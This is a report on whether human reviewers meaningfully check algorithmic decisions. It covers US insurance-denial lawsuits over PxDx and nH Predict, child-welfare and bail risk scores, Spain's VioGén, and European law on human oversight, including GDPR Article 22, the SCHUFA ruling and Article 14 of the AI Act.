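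The lawsuit, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, began in California in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd agreed with Cigna that Suzanne Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

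The case is still running. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed only Abbas and left the claims of two other plaintiffs and the proposed class in place, although Georgetown Law lists an "order of dismissal" in August 2026. The remaining parties then proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

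### A doctor who took too long

PxDx apparently gave doctors nothing to read. Debby Day, a doctor who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, read the files and says this got her into trouble. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), she says she kept finding mistakes in cases that Cigna nurses in the Philippines had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain denial.

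Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. Day says her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She said that denying cases was "how you hit your numbers."

This is one former employee's account, and it concerns mistakes by nurses, not by an algorithm. But a speed target would discourage doctors from correcting either kind of mistake. A doctor who spends 20 minutes correcting a file looks four times slower than one who signs it in five, and the figures don't include the wrongful denial that the first doctor prevented. Day had the knowledge to notice errors and the authority to reverse them, but by her account she risked her job by continuing to do so.

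### nH Predict

The second algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long patients will need care after they leave hospital, for example in a nursing facility that provides rehabilitation. It does this by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients. The software comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and which has also worked for Humana.

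Van Terheyden had already had his test when Cigna refused to pay, but a patient in a nursing facility may learn that coverage will end in two days, and must then leave or start paying. JoAnne Barrows was 86 when she broke her leg in November 2021, and her doctors told her to put no weight on it for six weeks. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana, the insurer stopped covering her rehabilitation after about two weeks, and she lost her appeals. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of care for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a fractured leg and ankle, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

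Both lawsuits allege that the insurers used nH Predict in place of doctors, which the companies deny. Humana has called the claims false, McKnight's reports. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the fullest account of how its staff work. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve further care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decides it using Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict.

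Even if all this is accurate, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. Care coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, though UnitedHealth says that their clinical judgement comes first and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. Suppose doctors wrongly refuse 10% of qualifying patients each time they consider a case. If each decision is independent, a qualifying patient whose case goes to a doctor five times has a 41% risk of at least one wrongful denial. A forecast that led to earlier or more frequent referrals could therefore increase wrongful denials even if no doctor saw it.

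### The alleged 1% target

In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that the companies set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from it. They cite reporting by the news site STAT for both claims. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that the target appears in naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

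One percent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator who approved even one extra day would miss it.

A target for a coordinator's average would leave only a little more room. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coordinator has 100 patients with a forecast of 20 days each, and that the forecast is right on average but individual needs vary around it with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator who gave every patient exactly the care they needed would still miss the target about 80% of the time, purely by chance. To hit it reliably, the coordinator would have to give more weight to the forecast and less to each patient's needs. An average over tens of thousands of patients would be far easier to meet, so the level at which naviHealth applied any target matters a great deal.

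Under such a target, the coordinator could still approve another week for a patient who needed it, but each approval beyond the forecast would count against them, while a referral to a medical director would not. The director might deny the care after an honest review, without knowing that the coordinator would have approved it without the target. Michigan's consultants proposed a similar imbalance for unemployment claims, under which examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software.

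UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. This addresses only part of the allegation, because the pressure could fall on the post-acute care coordinators. The company argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its *Order* (March 2026) and told UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of both groups, going back to November 2017.

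The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with its software, so the algorithm may not have caused it. The records from before 2019 could help separate the algorithm's effect from that of the staff and procedures.

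### What the Lokken and Barrows suits can decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the Medicare Act overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs argue that the company had broken its contract. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. As in the other case, the court is not deciding whether the patients should have received more care.

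The Barrows suit took a similar course. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) lets customers argue that they paid premiums for an individual assessment but got an algorithmic one. Under this theory, even customers who never filed an insurance claim could recover money. MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI in coverage decisions* (2025) reports that claims of fraud and unjust enrichment also survived.

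Neither case is close to trial. In the Barrows case, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky (*Order*, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class-action status and allowed arguments about it until April 2027. In the Lokken case, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer in September and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. A win for the plaintiffs would show that the insurers did not provide the review they had promised, but not how many of the denials were medically wrong.

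### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The best-known number in the Lokken case is the "90% error rate" that the complaint attributes to nH Predict. News stories and social media posts have repeated it. The figure comes from an allegation that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. The plaintiffs make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

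At an appeal rate of 0.2%, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800. Judging from the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

Patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, since people with a strong case have more reason to try. In an invented example, 20,000 of the 100,000 denials are wrong. Of the wrongly denied patients, 180 (0.9%) appeal, and all win. Of the other 80,000, 20 (0.025%) appeal, and all lose. Patients therefore win 90% of appeals, even though only 20% of denials are wrong.

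Selection could also work in the other direction, leaving many mistakes among the denials nobody challenged. The plaintiffs argue that many patients are too ill to appeal, and this effect could arise if the sickest patients are both the most likely to need care and the least able to appeal. A successful appeal also does not always prove that the first decision was wrong, because the patient may have submitted new evidence or become sicker in the meantime.

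The 0.2% figure also describes a different kind of insurance, because the complaint takes it from a study of 2021 plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. For Medicare Advantage itself, Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed, or had to reverse, at least 307,000 decisions, nearly 10% of all denials. This is a firmer reason for concern than the 90% figure, although it covers denials for every kind of treatment, not just those involving nH Predict.

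If wrongly denied patients appeal at the same 12% rate as other denied patients, about 88% of wrongful denials will stand even if every one of their appeals succeeds.

Michigan largely avoided the selection problem when it re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Insurers or courts could similarly review a random sample of denials. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs records from such a sample, though to help identify more of the staff involved, and that they never replied. If outside doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen files without knowing which patients had appealed, they could estimate the share of wrongful denials to within about five percentage points.

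## Child welfare and court cases in which people override the algorithm

Reviewers sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screen calls about possible child abuse and neglect. These screeners had the caller's account and extensive records on the family, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly had no patient file to read. When a software fault produced some wrong risk scores, the screeners followed those scores less often than the correct ones.

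### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

A call screener decides whether Allegheny County should investigate a family. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but leaves most decisions to the screener. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records such as earlier child welfare cases and criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely the county is to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to call about the child again, and displays the highest score for any child in the family. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation. Despite the name, a screener can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

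The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some of its inputs as zero, so part of a family's history could be missing from the score, though most scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones the tool should have displayed. The fault had created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up themselves, because it would have meant planting wrong scores in real child abuse cases.

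Screeners overrode the tool in 34% of all the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, and in 43% of those it marked by mistake. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to investigate the underscored cases, since more than half of those investigations led the county to offer services, compared with 15% of the others.

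The screeners investigated 71% of mandatory cases after the tool was introduced, up from 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory before then, so they had not simply ignored it.

These results don't show that screeners knew a score was wrong. A screener who reads the records and treats the score as only one factor will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not find it. The screeners' review limited the damage in individual cases but apparently did not lead anyone to repair the software.

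### Why the screeners did well

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Screeners could look up the family's records themselves, and the fault had not altered those records. The screeners could also disagree with the score, though they sometimes needed approval. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records. Staff who have always had a score might do worse. The researchers could not test these conditions separately because all the screeners shared them.

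The fault was also unusually easy to compensate for, because the correct information was elsewhere in the computer system. But if a model gives too much weight to a factor such as a family's past use of public services, the records will match the score and nothing will look wrong.

### Racial gaps in investigations

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool rated as high-risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap was 7.8 points before the county adopted the tool, so the screeners mainly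 kept it from widening.

A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better for the children. In the first version of the analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners who used it, but after the county supplied better data, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure because an investigation can lead to the removal that the tool predicts.

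### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose scores were available to the team later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

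The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since seeing it did not make them investigate more high-scoring children. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, so the workers always had information beyond it. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them focus on what had changed in the family.

The teams' overrides also seem to have been well chosen. Among top-scoring children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was close to average if the team had seen the score and much higher if it had not. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

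The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills simulated one, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm, and found that the teams with the score did slightly but not significantly better. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped workers than that workers with the score made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone.

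### Judges who override risk scores

Overriding an algorithm does not necessarily correct an error. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Bail judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm scores both risks and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

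A judge may override the algorithm simply to release more people, which says nothing about skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested. If only 13 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's choices added three cases. (These numbers are invented.)

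The 13 is hard to estimate because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The outcomes of those judges' cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave if released.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

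The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A court could not easily reserve overrides for its better judges, because the estimates are too imprecise to show which judges they are.

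The Allegheny screeners had an easier task than these judges because they had to improve on scores with missing data, while the judges had to predict better than a working algorithm. The judges also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

Not every court study favours the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk score did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. This finding and those that favour the algorithm could both be right, since Angelova and colleagues also found some judges who beat the algorithm.

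### Overrides that reflect different aims

Judges can also override a risk score because they have aims other than accurately predicting future crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies sentencing in Virginia, which uses a risk score to recommend some people convicted of nonviolent crimes for alternatives to prison. Judges overrode 57% of recommendations for an alternative and 27% of recommendations against one, according to figures cited in *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article about immigration detention.

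Many of the Virginia overrides favoured young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety from the scores and no fall in imprisonment. If judges had followed the recommendations strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges were wrong depends on how much a sentence should reflect risk, and measuring the accuracy of the scores cannot answer that question.

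### Green and Chen's experiments

Ben Green's survey of review policies found that people cannot do what the policies ask. In 2019, he and the computer scientist Yiling Chen also ran online experiments in which participants made predictions with the help of a risk assessment. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were. They did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and they used it in biased ways. Presenting the algorithm's advice differently sometimes improved their predictions but did not solve these problems.

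The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom. But real bail judges also have trouble learning how good their predictions are, because they never find out what the people they detained would have done. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review that covers these experiments, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

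### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her a series of questions, and the software rates her risk from negligible to extreme, which helps determine what protection she gets. Officials say police accept the rating about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so it may be out of date. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025. The override rate since then is unclear.

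The override rate was low partly because officers could raise a rating but not lower it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Another text in the database says that officers raised ratings less often when they felt overworked, which would have nothing to do with the quality of the ratings.

In a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the women (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. That alone does not show that the ratings were uninformative. If, hypothetically, 80% of all the women assessed had such ratings, those women would have been less likely than the others to be killed.

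From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The ministry kept the sorting criteria secret, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's group. It is unclear how often staff did so.

The Polish staff could affect a result through the answers they entered, without overriding it, so even an exact override rate would understate their influence. They had to fit people's circumstances into fixed answers, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that using the software required a great deal of judgement.

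### What a low override rate can mean

In an invented example, two police forces each rate 10,000 cases and change 5% of the ratings. Force A has a good algorithm, and its officers may change any rating. Force B has a poor algorithm, and its officers may change a rating only when a manual orders it, for example after a threat with a gun.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings before review | 600 | 3,000 |
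| Wrong ratings that officers correct | 450 | 500 |
| Correct ratings that officers change | 50 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong ratings after review | 200 | 2,500 |

Force B's officers have no power to change the rating in 9,500 cases, so their review of those cases is nominal, but the force's override rate is the same as Force A's. An auditor could tell the forces apart by having experts reassess 200 randomly chosen cases with unchanged ratings, without showing them the ratings. The auditor would expect about three errors at Force A and 53 at Force B.

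The forces could also record how often officers override ratings known to be wrong, as the Allegheny fault accidentally allowed researchers to do. Force A's officers correct 75% of the wrong ratings and Force B's only 17%. A police force should not insert wrong ratings into live cases, but it could use them to test officers on old cases.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes US immigration officers who almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, even after the agency changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release, and suggests that the officers may have lacked the independence to disagree. When decisions follow the software however the agency adjusts it, the reviewers are probably contributing little.

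Changes in an override rate can be just as hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases. One likely reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation can cite it if the defendant commits a crime.

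### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis cited in *Humanwashing*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding AI improved people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations where they were already better than the AI, but adding a person where the AI was better lowered performance by 0.54.

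One paper that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed tested people on two tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

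If an agency adopts an algorithm because it is more accurate than the agency's staff, letting those staff override it will often make the results worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, they again found that AI improves people's performance, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The uncertainty ranges for this figure and the earlier 0.23 overlap, so the difference does not show that people and AI have become worse at working together.

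People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The Colorado tool divided the work somewhat like this, with the model summarising a family's past and social workers assessing the new allegation.

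## Laws that demand meaningful human review

Allegheny County's call screeners could read a family's records and disagree with the risk score. The European Union has tried to give reviewers that freedom by law. It began by restricting decisions made without human involvement. But an organisation can get round such a rule by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, so regulators, courts and later drafters have tried to define what a real reviewer does.

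### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as when software refuses an online loan application. The EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023) treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right.

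The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. It must also give meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

Suppose a lender's software refuses applicants automatically. The lender needs one of the exceptions and has to explain its decisions to anyone who asks. If it instead pays an employee to spend a second clicking "confirm" on each refusal, the decisions are no longer solely automated on a literal reading of the law. The lender then needs no exception, and applicants lose the right to an explanation.

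European data protection regulators rejected this reading in guidelines they first adopted in 2017, before the GDPR applied. As Metikoš (2023) summarises their test in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data. Michigan's unemployment examiners, who had to apply the software's own rules, would have failed this test.

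### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified as OQ in the CJEU's judgment asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

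In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ban therefore covers the score unless an exception applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provides one. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

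The judgment makes it much harder for a credit agency to avoid responsibility by pointing to a bank employee's involvement, but it does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The outcome would be less clear if banks followed the score in 80% of cases instead of nearly all. The test also measures the score's influence, not the quality of the review. That was probably the right measure for OQ, because her problem was that nobody would tell her what the score was based on.

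The same reasoning might apply to the Dutch benefits office's risk scores, since a high score could delay a new applicant's payments before any official had reached a conclusion.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court held that the right to this information covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so the companies had a strong reason to show that people had been involved.

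In one case, Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers, who lost a significant amount of income. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found the review to be only a symbolic act. The court did not assume this in every case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests, but a fourth driver's claim failed.

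The companies had to disclose the factors their systems considered and how much weight these carried overall, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The court accepted that trade secrets could limit the disclosure but did not accept that they justified withholding everything.

Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, in a case about two drivers from the UK and Portugal (ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

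Metikoš objects to the limit on the right to an explanation, because an algorithm can play a crucial role even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020 when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, an organisation with genuine reviewers has to explain less than one with nominal reviewers. That might be reasonable if genuine reviewers explained their own decisions, but a driver can't easily tell whether a review was genuine without the information that the right would provide.

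### Dutch guidance and the UK's 2025 law

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance about what makes human intervention meaningful. The draft covered formal authority as well as practical conditions, such as time pressure and the design of the reviewer's screen. Including practical conditions is useful because a reviewer can have full power to change a decision but only seconds to do it.

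The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the European regulators' test into statute. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

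But the same Act narrows the ban mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, a company can rely on software alone if it informs people and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Companies therefore have less reason to employ people just to click "confirm", but review often comes only after a complaint.

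### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly addresses providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. It must supply the system so that its overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

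The first is to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. This may be difficult when the provider has built its product on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the provider may lack technical information about the model, which could make it hard for the employer to oversee its hiring software. Reviewers also can't detect many faults, such as a badly set threshold for sepsis alerts, by looking at single cases.

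Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a psychological effect that statutes rarely name. Awareness is a weak remedy, however. In Skitka's flight simulations, reminders to verify an automated aid's advice did not significantly reduce errors.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever explanation tools are available. The clinicians who saw heat maps from a biased X-ray model had such a tool, but most still missed the bias.

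Overseers must then be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This power would have helped in Australia, where officials had no way to record that a job seeker lacked a good excuse but should keep their payment anyway. But it covers only the system's output. Detroit's detective could disregard the facial recognition match but not cancel the arrest warrant that followed from it.

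Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. This requirement makes most sense for machinery and for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions. Stopping a credit scoring system will not help an applicant it has already refused.

This list of five abilities leaves out much of what determines whether people use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which tiredness can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 covers power and knowledge thoroughly but barely touches on motivation. Pressure to work faster, like the pressure Debby Day described at Cigna, can weaken that motivation.

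Faas and colleagues also asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. A system could give reviewers all five abilities and still assign them more work than they can do in the time allowed.

### The two-person check

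Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security video against a police database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The word "separately" could mean that the second person must compare the faces without knowing the first person's answer, or only that both must sign, as in Detroit. The Act's preamble supports the second reading, which is easier to satisfy, because it says automatic records of the two verifications could be sufficient. The Act also requires these systems to log who verified a result, but not how they reached their conclusion.

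Even a separate check would not solve the problem of look-alikes. The rule also has a large exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the areas where a wrong identification can lead to detention.

When police search recorded images, a separate provision in Article 26 bars them from taking a decision that harms someone based "solely" on such a system's output. The word "solely" raises the same difficulty as it does in the GDPR, and police might get round the ban by adding a lineup, as some American forces did.

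### What deployers have to do

Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that use credit scoring, must also assess the risks to people's rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. This part of the Act is the closest to Ben Green's institutional oversight, though it requires neither evidence that the review works nor public approval.

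The provider therefore has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to assign it to a suitable person. The Act does not explicitly require either of them to show that this person catches errors. A strict regulator could require something similar based on the word "effectively", since if nobody oversees a system successfully, then arguably people cannot oversee it effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this would be hard because there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

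Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can see whether a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but that this is poor evidence of whether that person can override the system when it matters. But regulators could ask a bank to test its reviewers on old applications with known errors.

### Dates, standards and guidelines

These obligations do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, lending and policing. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

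European standards bodies are supposed to turn Article 14 into technical requirements that providers can follow. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and it is unclear when the standard on human oversight will be ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14 in the meantime.

The European Commission has been drafting guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and its consultation on them closed in June 2026. A system used in a listed area can fall outside the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions. Bauer reports that, under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in practice overturn its output. Data protection regulators interpreted the word "solely" in much the same way nearly nine years earlier.

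### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's own scientists have tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the aims of Article 14. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

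The applicants were real people. The "job applicants" had already spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the "borrowers" had already received money and decided how much to return. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. In the first, 460 people chose alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had helped or harmed an applicant.

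| Group | Effect on choices by gender | Effect on choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They were warned about bias, given an explanation of each recommendation and completely free to override it, which is most of what Article 14 requires. The AI still shifted their preference from women to men.

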